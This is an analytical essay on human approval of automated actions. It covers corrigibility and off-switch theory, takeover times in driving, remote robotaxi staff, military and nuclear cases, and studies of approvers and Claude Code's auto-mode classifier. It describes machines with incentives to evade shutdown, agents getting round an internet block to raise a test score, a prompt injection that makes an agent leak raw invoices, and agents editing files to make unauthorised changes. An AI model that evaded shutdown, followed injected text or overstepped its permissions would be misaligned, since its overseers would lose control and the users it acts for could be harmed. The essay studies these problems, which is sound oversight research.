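Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, describes a fault that the trial would miss. Suppose the robot represents a good action and a bad one as the same action. It sees the human choose that action every time, concludes that its predictions are perfect, and after the trial performs the bad version forever. The rounds in Milli and colleagues' simplified model are also independent, so a mistake in one cannot affect later ones. That makes disobedience look safer than it would be for a machine capable of irreversible harm.

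Watching people doesn't always reveal their goals, even when the observer's model of them is right and they make no mistakes. A cook chopping onions might be making soup or curry, and asking could settle it at once. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that when an action is best under two possible goals, seeing a perfectly rational person take it can leave an observer uncertain which goal the person has.

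### Wanting to defer and needing permission

AI safety researchers call a machine corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it or shut it down, even though a goal-directed agent usually has reasons to resist. The definition comes from a 2015 paper by Nate Soares and three colleagues. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) compares an incorrigible machine to an employee who ignores criticism and is crafty enough to block every attempt to fire them.

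Carey lists four conditions that Soares and colleagues set for a corrigible system. It should have an incentive to shut down when someone presses the shutdown button, no incentive to prevent the press, and no incentive to press the button itself. It should also have an incentive to create other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too. A system that meets these conditions has an incentive to defer.

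A machine built to need permission may have no incentive to defer to a person. The robot in the off-switch game could act without a human, so it does not require one by the removal test. It waits because waiting scores better on its own objective, whereas an approval gate is supposed to prevent action without permission whatever the machine's objective is.

Carey shows how each arrangement can fail. In one example, a machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action that is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. Only the human knows which. In one case in ten, a programmer has written a plus sign instead of a minus sign, and the machine counts the −50 as +54. It then takes the risky action whatever the human recommends. The outcome is therefore −50 in 5% of cases, which subtracts 2.5 from the average. The other cases can't make up for this because none is worth more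 than 2.

Adding a shutdown button changes nothing if the machine can decide whether to obey it. The faulty machine is unsure about the human's preferences, as the theory recommends, but under every possibility it considers, the risky action is better than shutting down. If the programmers force the machine to stop on command, the human can recommend the safe action and shut down any machine that ignores the advice. The outcome is then worth 1 with a working machine and 0 with a faulty one, for an average of 0.9.

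The forced shutdown works only as long as the machine cannot avoid situations in which the button operates. In Carey's example, if the faulty machine has another route to the risky outcome, it takes it and the average is negative again. A large reward for shutting down does not help, because working machines then shut down as well and accomplish nothing. The programmers could try to make the machine indifferent by giving it the same reward for shutting down as it expected from continuing. This works if avoiding the button leaves the machine worse off, but fails if avoiding it brings even a trivial benefit, such as spare parts from the button.

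Depending on people often gives a machine a much larger benefit from bypassing them. In the cooling plant, requiring approval from a perfect approver who is present 95% of the time is worth 3.55, while acting alone is worth 4. A machine that fully shared its owners' values would gain 0.45 per decision by bypassing the requirement. The owners could remove this incentive by answering more reliably or giving the plant a safe state.

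It would be harder to get a machine to defer if it had learned to maximise the number of settings it changed. Even a perfect, instant and permanently available engineer would lower that machine's score by a tenth, by refusing the tenth of its proposals that were bad. Faster answers reduce the machine's incentive to avoid the engineer but cannot eliminate it. OpenAI's agents had a comparable incentive in July 2026, when the block on internet access kept them from getting a better test score.

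Carey recommends pairing a shutdown module small and simple enough for engineers to verify its code rigorously with a machine that has an incentive to preserve the module and none to damage or ignore it. The module would guard against errors in the machine's goals, and the incentives would discourage the machine from trying to get around the module. Carey thought such a design was feasible but did not provide one. The examples show only that these failures are possible, and don't establish that they are common.

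More recently, Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* claims the first complete formal solution to corrigibility in the off-switch game, including versions with many steps and hidden information. The machine has five separate goals in strict order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the off switch accessible, being truthful, having little impact and, last, performing its task. Because the order is strict, no amount of success at the task can make up for a failure to defer. Another proposal, "Corrigibility as a Singular Target", summarised by Wilbin, makes corrigibility the machine's only goal, arguing that any other main goal creates pressure against it. Under either proposal, developers must still build a machine that has these priorities and confirm that it does, and the difficulty of doing so is what led designers to require a human in the first place.

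### Learning when to ask

Requiring a human operator would harm reliability and response time much less if the machine asked for help only when it needed to. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, investigated whether a machine can learn to do this when some mistakes are irreparable. Their machine faces a long series of situations, and in each one it either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what they would do. Every action carries some chance of catastrophe, and the machine's score is the probability of getting through the whole series without one.

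A machine that takes a 0.1% risk of catastrophe in each of 10,000 decisions has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe in all of them. Plaut and colleagues prove that without further assumptions, any machine that asks a mentor about a shrinking share of its decisions is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor would never cause one. The proof divides the possible situations into so many unrelated regions that the machine cannot ask about most of them. It has to guess in the regions it hasn't asked about, and its wrong guesses accumulate.

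Two assumptions avoid this result. The first is that similar situations call for similar actions, so advice about one case is nearly as good for a similar one. The second is that the mentor decides by a rule from a known family simple enough to learn. The machine keeps a weighted list of candidate rules, asks the mentor for help at random from time to time, and gives less weight to rules that don't match the mentor's choices. It also asks whenever its proposed action has no precedent in a similar case. As the series of decisions gets longer, the machine becomes almost as safe as the mentor, and the share of decisions on which it needs help approaches zero.

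That share may approach zero extremely slowly. If it takes n numbers to describe a situation, the guaranteed upper limit on questions over T decisions grows roughly as T<sup>(4n+1)/(4n+2)</sup>. Leaving out constants and logarithms, a million decisions could require about 100,000 questions when n = 1 and about 720,000 when n = 10. With n = 10, the limit would not fall to one question per ten decisions until the machine had made about 10<sup>42</sup> decisions. A real system might need far fewer questions, but the theorem alone does not guarantee that the person can leave soon.

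A machine can also avoid catastrophe by doing nothing useful, so Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extended the theory to machines that must earn rewards in a world where some choices cannot be undone. In their "Heaven or Hell" problem, one of two untried actions leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever. The machine gets only one try, so it cannot learn the answer by experiment, but it can ask a mentor who knows. Under assumptions like the earlier ones, they prove that the machine's average reward catches up with the mentor's while its questions again become rarer.

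Both guarantees are relative to the mentor, so a machine with a careless mentor may learn to be careless. In the 2024 paper, Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no almost perfectly safe mentor exists for a high-stakes use, it may be better to avoid that use. The mentor in these models also answers every question before the machine has to act, so a = 1 and c = 0 in the cooling plant example. One of Plaut and colleagues' practical examples is a backup driver in a self-driving car, who would have to understand an unfamiliar situation and respond while the car was still moving towards it.

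## Whether a person can act in time

A backup driver can respond in time only if the response takes no longer than the response-time budget. The budget is the time from the first sign of a problem to the last moment at which action still helps. The response time runs from that same first sign until the driver's action has an effect. If the response takes longer than the budget, the driver's skill and judgement make no difference.

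A response has up to seven steps. The machine detects the problem, alerts the person and, if the person is somewhere else, transmits what they need to know. The person works out what is happening, decides what to do and does it. Then the action has to take effect. Most of these steps can't begin until the previous one has finished, so their times add up.

### A stationary truck

Suppose a car is driving itself at 25 metres per second (90 km/h, or 56 mph) when the vehicle in front changes lanes and reveals a stationary truck. Under hard braking on a dry road, the car slows by about 7 metres per second every second, so it needs 45 metres to stop. Its designers have left emergency braking to the driver, who is reading. The times below are illustrative, but the driver's three steps add up to 2.7 seconds, close to the average researchers have measured.

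| Step | Seconds | Metres travelled |
|---|---|---|
| Software recognises the truck | 0.5 | 12.5 |
| Warning sounds | 0.1 | 2.5 |
| Driver looks up and understands | 1.5 | 37.5 |
| Driver decides to brake | 0.5 | 12.5 |
| Driver moves a foot and presses the pedal | 0.7 | 17.5 |
| Brakes reach full force | 0.3 | 7.5 |
| Total | 3.6 | 90 |

If the truck is 150 metres away when it comes into view, the car must be braking at full force within 4.2 seconds to avoid a crash. The response takes 3.6 seconds, so the car stops with 15 metres to spare. If the truck is only 100 metres away, the car must be braking at full force within 2.2 seconds, so the same response is too slow and the car hits the truck at about 79 km/h. At a higher speed of 120 km/h, a truck 150 metres away would leave only 2.1 seconds.

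A car that braked without waiting for the driver's approval would need 0.8 seconds to react and would stop 35 metres short of the truck 100 metres away. But this assumes the software has identified the truck with high confidence. If the car braked hard for every possible obstacle, it would sometimes stop for a plastic bag, and the car behind might run into it. Leaving the decision to the driver guards against that mistake but adds 70 metres to the stopping distance.

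The driver could also steer around the truck, which may still work when it is too late to brake. *Age-related effects of executive function on takeover performance in automated driving* describes a simulator experiment on nearly the same problem. The car was moving at 25 metres per second and signalled the driver to take over 100 metres before a stationary truck. Cars spaced 50 metres apart were passing in the next lane. The drivers had four seconds to take the wheel, find a gap and move into it.

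### How long drivers take

Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, timed how long 26 drivers in a simulator took to resume control when the car asked them to in non-emergency conditions. The drivers were either watching the automated system or reading. Those with nothing to read typically took about four and a half seconds. Their times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds, according to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Over to You, Automation* (2017). Reading made responses slower and more varied.

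These times were much longer than those in earlier studies, presumably because nobody was in a hurry. Someone who takes 26 seconds when nothing is wrong might respond far more quickly to a truck in the road. Still, Eriksson and Stanton were studying routine handovers, such as a planned exit from a motorway, and even then the driver has to take over before the car reaches the exit.

For urgent cases, the best summary is probably *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019). It combines 129 experiments with 4,556 participants and collects 520 average takeover times, each for one group of drivers under one set of conditions. Takeover time ran from the request, or from the hazard itself if the car gave no warning, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The overall average was 2.72 seconds, and the group averages ranged from 0.69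 to 19.79 seconds. The slowest group had a 60-second countdown, so its members had little reason to rush. Individual drivers must have varied even more, since each of the 520 figures is an average.

Drivers holding a phone or another device took about 1.3 seconds longer to take over from the automation than drivers with both hands free. Drivers took over about 1.4 seconds sooner when they could hear or feel the warning than when they could only see it, although few studies tested this directly. Age had no consistent effect. Drivers were about a second faster the second time they took over. This is a concern for real roads, because drivers will get less practice as automation improves.

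Drivers who had more time to take over took about 1.35 seconds longer on average, checking their mirrors or adjusting their seats before taking the wheel. Zhang and colleagues therefore advise against treating a short takeover time as a design goal. A quick response may only mean that the situation was urgent, and several experiments found that drivers short of time braked or swerved dangerously.

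*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles to find out how much warning drivers need before taking control. Recommendations in the studies it compares range from 5 to 15 seconds. Researchers most often test 7 seconds, but the experiment that popularised this figure also found that drivers given 7 seconds had a poor grasp of their surroundings. At 120 km/h, a car that gives 7 seconds' warning has to detect the problem 233 metres ahead.

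Beyond a certain point, giving drivers more warning does little for safety, and they may take a very early takeover request for a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues suggest adapting the warning time to the driver and the situation so that it exceeds the expected takeover time by a small margin. The car would have to predict how long a particular driver will take, which is difficult because, by their count, 23 factors affect takeover time, many of them connected with one another.

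### Why the slowest drivers matter most

The average takeover time is a poor guide to how often drivers will be late, because some drivers take several times as long as the rest. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues cite, young drivers who had been reading took 3.61 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.79. If the times followed a log-normal curve, as human response times often do, about 5% of these drivers would have taken longer than 7 seconds. At that rate, a fleet that made 10,000 takeover requests a day, each with 7 seconds' warning, would get about 500 late responses, even though the average driver needed only about half that time. Extending the warning to 10 seconds would reduce the number to about 80.

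Even these figures may be optimistic. Zhang and colleagues point out that the experimenters' averages exclude drivers who never responded. They also warn that accidents may come from extremely rare cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, which no experiment with a few dozen alert volunteers will capture. They therefore decline to recommend any particular warning time as safe.

Liang and colleagues cite a study of 1,143 takeovers in real cars, reported by four manufacturers, from which they calculate an average takeover time of 1.14 seconds. The drivers were probably professionals whose job was to watch the road, so we can infer little from their times about how quickly someone who has been watching a film would take over.

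Timing a takeover only until the driver presses the pedal or turns the wheel understates how long it takes, because the driver may still not have the car under control. *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* reports the two stages separately for 540 simulated takeovers. Drivers took an average of 3.12 seconds to press the takeover button and another 3.89 seconds to regain control. The first stage never lasted longer than 5.55 seconds, but the second lasted up to 21.2 seconds. A designer who allowed time only for the button press would give drivers less than half the time they needed on average.

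Some cars give far less warning than any of these studies recommend. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes tests on real vehicles in which two cars drifted out of their lanes when their steering systems reached their limits. On average, the warning to take over came 0.56 seconds before one car left its lane and 0.47 seconds before the other did. Hardly any driver can respond that fast, so the only safe way to use such a system is to watch the road continuously and not rely on the warning.

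### Robotaxis and their remote staff

When a robotaxi asks for help, the person who answers may be on another continent, so the response includes time for transmission. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about these delays. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* gives the replies, which are for one direction only:

| Company | Usual delay (milliseconds) | Worst case (milliseconds) |
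|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 | 500 |
| Waymo, staff in the US | 150 | – |
| Waymo, staff in the Philippines | 250 | – |
| Nuro | 200 | – |
| Motional | 300 from the car, 80 to it | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 |

Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. Markey's office regards the range as a serious risk and criticises Waymo in particular for using staff abroad. It cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. It acknowledges that no research has established what delay would make remote assistance dangerous, in which people respond to requests from the car but do not drive it.

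The companies reply that the delay hardly matters because their vehicles never depend on a prompt answer for safety. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, told Senator Markey that an Aurora driverless truck should perform a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if nobody answers it. Waymo likewise told him in a letter that it does not design remote assistance to prevent collisions. Its cars keep driving while they wait, and they resolve the vast majority of their questions before the person replies.

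Waymo also told Markey that the average time from request to answer, including transmission in both directions, is "a matter of seconds". If that means five seconds, a car moving at 30 mph would travel 67 metres before the answer arrived, less than 7 of them during transmission to and from the Philippines. Moving the work to the United States would save a fifth of a second. Most of the remaining time is spent assigning the question to someone and waiting for that person to look at the scene and choose an answer. The wait can be much longer when many cars send requests at once.

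The concern about milliseconds therefore seems misplaced. A quarter-second network delay is unimportant if the car can always look after itself, as the companies claim, and if it can't, the several seconds a person takes to respond are a much bigger danger. Markey's office has a stronger case when it asks whether the staff know American road rules and how often cars need help, which all seven companies refused to disclose. It cites a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker, an error that a faster connection would not necessarily have prevented.

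Transmission delay matters more when a person drives the car remotely, because each correction depends on an up-to-date image. Tesla allows remote driving only as a last resort. Its staff can take control when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. At 10 mph, the car travels 1.3 metres during a 300-millisecond delay.

Motional's cars can stop safely without help, but they may need a person to finish the journey. If the remote staff can't resolve the problem, the car stays where it is, and the company may send someone to deal with it. Meanwhile the passengers lose time, and the car may block the road.

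### The crash in Tempe

In March 2018 a self-driving test car operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. One employee was behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the seconds before the crash.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg several seconds before the impact, when the car could still have stopped. But the software kept reclassifying her, variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path.

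When the software finally recognised that a collision was imminent, it did not brake, because Uber's engineers had programmed it to wait briefly in such situations. They were worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve without reason. Volvo, the car's manufacturer, had fitted its own emergency braking system, but Uber disabled it whenever the test software was driving. A warning reached the operator only a fraction of a second before the impact. She had spent much of the journey looking down at her phone, and she looked up too late, braking only after the car had hit Herzberg.

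The Board put the operator's inattention first among the causes and found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also criticised Uber's assessment of the risks and its supervision of operators. Both findings seem right. An operator watching the road could have detected Herzberg without a warning, but the warning came too late for an operator relying on it, since even the quickest groups in Zhang and colleagues' review needed more than half a second to respond.

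The operator was required for emergency braking but not for driving, by the removal test. Uber had given her the task with the least time to respond and had made continuing the default, so if she did nothing, the car carried on at nearly full speed. She would also rarely have to brake in an emergency, and would have to do it after hours in which the car drove well enough without her.

### The thirty-minute rule in nuclear power

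Nuclear engineers avoid this problem by assuming that people will be slow. When they analyse whether a plant could survive an accident, they may not count on any action by the operators until a set time has passed. This is often 30 minutes, though it varies with the country and the kind of accident. Until then, automatic systems must be able to shut the reactor down and keep it cool without the operators' help, although operators may act sooner if they can.

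Most of the half hour allowed for flipping a few switches is for working out which ones to flip. In the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, automatic pumps correctly started sending emergency cooling water into the reactor. The operators responded quickly enough, but they cut the flow because their instruments led them to believe that the reactor had too much water, when it was losing water.

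A carmaker could apply the same rule on a shorter scale. If it assumed that no driver would respond for 10 seconds, it would have to build a car that could operate safely without one for that long. From 25 metres per second, gentle braking would stop the car in 10 seconds, over 125 metres. The driver would then be needed only to get the car moving again. Stopping in a motorway lane is dangerous, so the car might also need to reach the hard shoulder.

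The 30-minute rule works only if automatic systems can protect the plant while everyone waits. A reactor in an emergency has already shut down, so the half hour is a safety margin. OpenAI's staff also have 30 minutes to deal with a severe security alert, but the agents may keep working during that time and could do harm.

### Three military cases

On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at the USS *Stark*, an American frigate in the Persian Gulf, and killed 37 sailors. The crew had been tracking the aircraft but did not realise in time that it had attacked. The ship's radar-guided Phalanx gun could shoot at incoming missiles without further orders, but nobody had switched it to automatic mode, and the *Stark* never fired a shot in its defence. A missile flying just below the speed of sound covers 20 kilometres in about a minute, and in that time the crew would have had to notice, identify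 and report the missile and switch on the gun.

The attack on the *Stark* is good evidence against making a ship's last defence wait for a person, although the ship's gun might have missed. It is weaker evidence for leaving the gun on automatic all the time. The Gulf was full of ships and aircraft that were no threat to the *Stark*, and the crew did not expect an Iraqi pilot to attack them.

The opposite danger is that a crew fires before it can check the system's output. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three men aboard the two aircraft. The system had mistaken the Tornado for an incoming missile, and the battery's crew had very little time to question the error. A person with only a few seconds and no other source of information can do little more than accept the system's output. Removing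 the crew would not have saved the Tornado, but a longer delay before firing might have.

Delay did help on 26 September 1983. Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet command centre when the early-warning satellites reported that the United States had launched several nuclear missiles. He told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He was not certain, but he thought a real attack would involve many more missiles, and he distrusted the new warning system. Some minutes later, ground radar still showed no missiles, which confirmed that he was right. The satellites had probably mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for the flames of rocket engines.

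We shouldn't conclude too much from Petrov. He had no authority to launch anything, so other people might still have stopped a war if he had reported an attack. Another officer on duty that night might have believed the computer. His case shows that a person *can* use a delay well, but he was partly lucky to have grounds for doubt that the system did not take into account.

In *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, Cowen and Williams (2021) consider how to choose between these risks when weapons travel at more than five times the speed of sound. They prefer active consent to an override, because having to consent keeps operators engaged and makes them less likely to trust the machine blindly. But they make an exception when almost no time is left. Directive 3000.09 makes a similar exception for the defence of crewed ships and bases.

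The problem with this exception is that it covers the situation the Patriot crews were in. When there is too little time to consult a person, there is often too little time to check the target, so the machine may respond quickly but wrongly. Designers can reduce the risk by limiting what the machine may do without consent, and where. A gun that fires only at small objects flying very fast towards the ship is less likely to hit a friendly aircraft than one that may fire at anything on its radar.

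### When slowness is the purpose

The *Stark* and Petrov cases differ most in the effect of delay. Every second brought the missile about 300 metres closer to the *Stark* and left the crew with fewer ways to stop it. For Petrov, every minute in which no missile appeared on radar made it more likely that the alarm was false. If the attack had been real, waiting would have left Soviet leaders less time to respond, but a mistaken launch would have been far worse.

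A designer can ask whether waiting brings evidence faster than it takes away options. When a pilot loses consciousness in a dive, waiting brings no useful evidence and leaves less time to recover, so some fighter aircraft pull up automatically. The owner of a database loses almost nothing if an AI agent waits until morning for permission to delete it, and by then someone may have noticed that the company still needs the records. In such a case, replacing the person with a faster approver would remove some of the protection, because the delay gives people time to catch a mistake.

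Uber's car needed to slow down at once when it could not identify what was ahead, but it could have waited for a person before speeding up again. Slowing down would have delayed the trip by a few seconds if the object had been harmless, and it would have given the operator more time to look.

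## Whether the approver catches the dangerous action

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi with nobody aboard stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas. Children were boarding, and the bus had its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent its remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still extended. There was no crash.

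The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. It is possible, but unconfirmed, that the assistant had a poor view or was misled by the traffic, since four other vehicles drove past the bus before the answer came. But the car had already reached a safe state, and it left that state because the assistant gave it the wrong answer.

Approvers can miss dangerous actions because dangerous requests are rare, attention fades, the machine is usually right, and a request often doesn't show what it will lead to.

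### Rare dangers

Airport screeners and radiologists also have to find something harmful among thousands of harmless cases. The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues simulated this task with artificial baggage images. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the share of targets that people missed quadrupled when targets appeared in 1% of the images instead of 50%. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that making targets rarer can raise the miss rate from 10% to 30–40% or more in a wide range of tasks. Trained radiologists and airport screeners show the same effect.

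When targets are rare, searchers' ability to tell a target from a harmless object hardly changes. They mainly demand more evidence before they report a target. They also search less. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes studies in which people looked at fewer objects in each image and answered "absent" sooner when targets were rare.

It is partly reasonable for an approver to demand more evidence before refusing a suspicious request. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous, and an unfamiliar web address appears in 90% of dangerous requests and 5% of safe ones. Among 100,000 requests, 90 dangerous ones and 4,995 safe ones would have an unfamiliar address, so about 98% of the requests with one would be safe. Refusing them all makes sense only if the harm from a dangerous request is more than about 55 times the benefit of a safe one. Approvers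 who learn from experience that odd-looking requests are fine are right about most of them, but will also approve the dangerous ones.

Feedback can make people more reluctant to report a rare target. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which this happened when people learned after every image whether they were right, because they were repeatedly told that "absent" was correct. In several recent experiments without feedback, the shift was small or missing. Someone who approves software actions arguably gets the harmful kind of feedback, since work continues normally after nearly every approval.

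Wolfe's group also tried seven ways of helping people find rare targets, including slower responses and searching in pairs. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that the only one that helped was inserting short bursts in which targets were common and people received feedback, though this also produced more false alarms. A company that planted fake dangerous requests to keep its approvers alert might therefore find that they catch more dangerous requests but also wrongly refuse more safe ones.

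### Attention over time

An approval request, like an X-ray image, usually stays on the screen until someone responds to it. A driver supervising an automated car has to notice things that soon pass, which is closer to what psychologists call vigilance. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* traces vigilance research to 1943, when the Royal Air Force commissioned Norman Mackworth to find out why its airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional irregular jumps. They missed more jumps the longer they watched.

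The decline in vigilance typically appears within 20 to 35 minutes, with half of it in the first 15, according to *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection*. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, review 75 years of attempts to explain it. Watchers may become worse at telling a signal from its background, more reluctant to report one, or both. An employer might correct reluctance with clearer instructions, but would probably need shorter shifts for a loss of perception.

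These findings fit the safety driver in Tempe better than office work. *Human Cognition Through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks* notes that many laboratory vigilance tasks are boring and demand little, while someone approving an AI agent's actions often has other work to do. That may be no safer, since Dhanorkar et al. (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, cite research showing that people monitor automation less closely when they are busy with other tasks.

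### Trust in a machine that is usually right

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. Linda Skitka and colleagues demonstrated it in 1999 with students doing a simulated flying task. All the students had instruments that showed what was happening, and some also had a computer aid that alerted them to events needing a response. When the aid failed to give an alert, the students who had it responded to 59% of the events, while those without it responded to 97% of the same events.

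Experience reduces people's bias toward accepting an AI system's suggestions but doesn't remove it. In a 2023 study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 45%.

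It is harder to find out whether trust grows to a harmful degree in ordinary work. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. Over seven months and 11,429 reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% in each reviewer's earlier reviews to 36.8% in the later ones, and requests for changes fell by half. The reviewers' comments on specific lines fell by 22% between the first tenth and the last tenth of their reviews.

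Approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period, so the reviewers were not simply becoming more lenient. But the AI agents received updates during those months, and Yu and colleagues had no measure of how good the agents' code was. They think the drop in comments points to habit rather than justified trust, but it is weak evidence for that, since better code also gives a reviewer less to comment on. Their data show that scrutiny fell, but not that reviewers let more faults through.

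### Requests that hide their consequences

Even an alert and sceptical approver can judge only what the request shows. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems involving AI agents and users' files. In 31 of them, the approval request showed the user a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run.

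Sometimes a requested action is dangerous only because of what the agent did before it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an outside auditor only summary totals. A malicious instruction hidden in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a report, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The agent is allowed to use the tool, the recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks fine unless the approver knows how the agent made the file.

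Hossain and colleagues tested four designs for such requests on 80 volunteers, 20 per design. Each volunteer judged six safe requests and six dangerous ones. The plainest design gave a short description of the action. The second added the exact details of the command. The third added the user's original instructions and a full log of what the agent had done. The fourth reorganised the facts from the third around a statement of the combined effect, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor.

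| Design | Dangerous requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 |
| Exact command | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 |
| Combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 |

Volunteers caught about 76% of dangerous requests, up from 45%, but wrong refusals rose from about 8% to 14% and the time per decision doubled. Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. It is uncertain whether organising those facts helped further, because after statistical adjustment the results are compatible with anything from 20 fewer dangerous approvals per hundred to 4 more. When the danger depended on a chain of several steps, volunteers with either of the two fullest designs approved 7 of 30 dangerous requests.

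These catch rates are probably higher than the same designs would achieve in practice, because half the requests were dangerous and the volunteers soon had reason to be suspicious. The statements about consequences were also correct by design. In real use, a monitoring program would have to work out the consequences, and the one Hossain and colleagues built found 89.2% of the violations in a separate test. If the program misses a violation, the approver sees a reassuring summary.

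### People and a classifier on the same commands

Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, has published the most direct measurement of how often approvers catch rare dangerous actions. Its coding tool, Claude Code, used to ask users to approve many of the agent's actions. In an alternative called auto mode, a separate AI program called a classifier allows or blocks each of those actions instead. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 7 August 2026) compares the two approaches.

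Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew it was a coding study and that they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one ordinary permission request. The research company recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran.

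The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. The classifier's rate did not change with the length of the session.

The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers blocked 6 that the classifier had allowed. It follows that both blocked 137 and neither blocked 110. A rule that stopped a command if either blocked it would have stopped 943, only six more than the classifier alone. A second check matters most for the commands the classifier missed, but the testers caught only about 5% of those, compared with about 15% of the commands it caught.

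The 13.6% catch rate may not hold for approvers in general. Anthropic was testing its own product, which is more attractive if users can safely stop answering requests. The testers had no code or data of their own at risk, and a developer whose own database was about to be deleted would probably look harder. Anthropic also doesn't list the commands. Nor does it report how many harmless requests the testers refused in this study, which matters because an approver who refused everything would have scored 100%.

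The direction of the result is harder to dismiss, because the gap is very large and the commands were meant to be obvious. Each tester also saw only one of them, which is closer to real use than an experiment in which half the requests are dangerous. Even at the start of a session, testers missed five out of six, so fatigue can't explain most of the misses.

Anthropic also had an AI model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The result agrees with the experiment but is weaker evidence, since users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work.

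It also reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. That rate alone shows very little about whether they catch the dangerous ones, because a perfect approver would approve 99.9% if only one request in 1,000 were dangerous.

An earlier post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, is more cautious about the classifier. It reports that the classifier let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent overstepped what the user wanted, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. The 52 cases came from actions that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged afterwards, so they leave out any overreach that nobody noticed. Anthropic concedes that the classifier is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully. The August study doesn't contradict this, because it measured how carefully people review in practice rather than how well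 they could review.

### The same classifier on borderline requests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode in April 2026 on much less obvious cases. It used 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but its limits were often vague. For example, a user might ask the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a computing cluster where other people's jobs had nearly the same names. The agent attempted 253 changes in response to these requests, of which 142 affected something the user had not authorised. Auto mode let 115 of those 142 through, a miss rate of 81%.

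Part of this high rate comes from changes that the classifier never checked. Auto mode allows the agent to edit files inside the user's project without a check, on the reasoning that programmers can review such edits afterwards. In the test, some of those files controlled jobs and stored data. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting something, it edited the file instead. The agent made 93 of the 253 changes this way, including 51 of the unauthorised ones.

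The classifier also did badly on the 160 changes it examined. It missed 64 of the 91 unauthorised changes (70.3%) and blocked 22 of the 69 authorised ones (31.9%).

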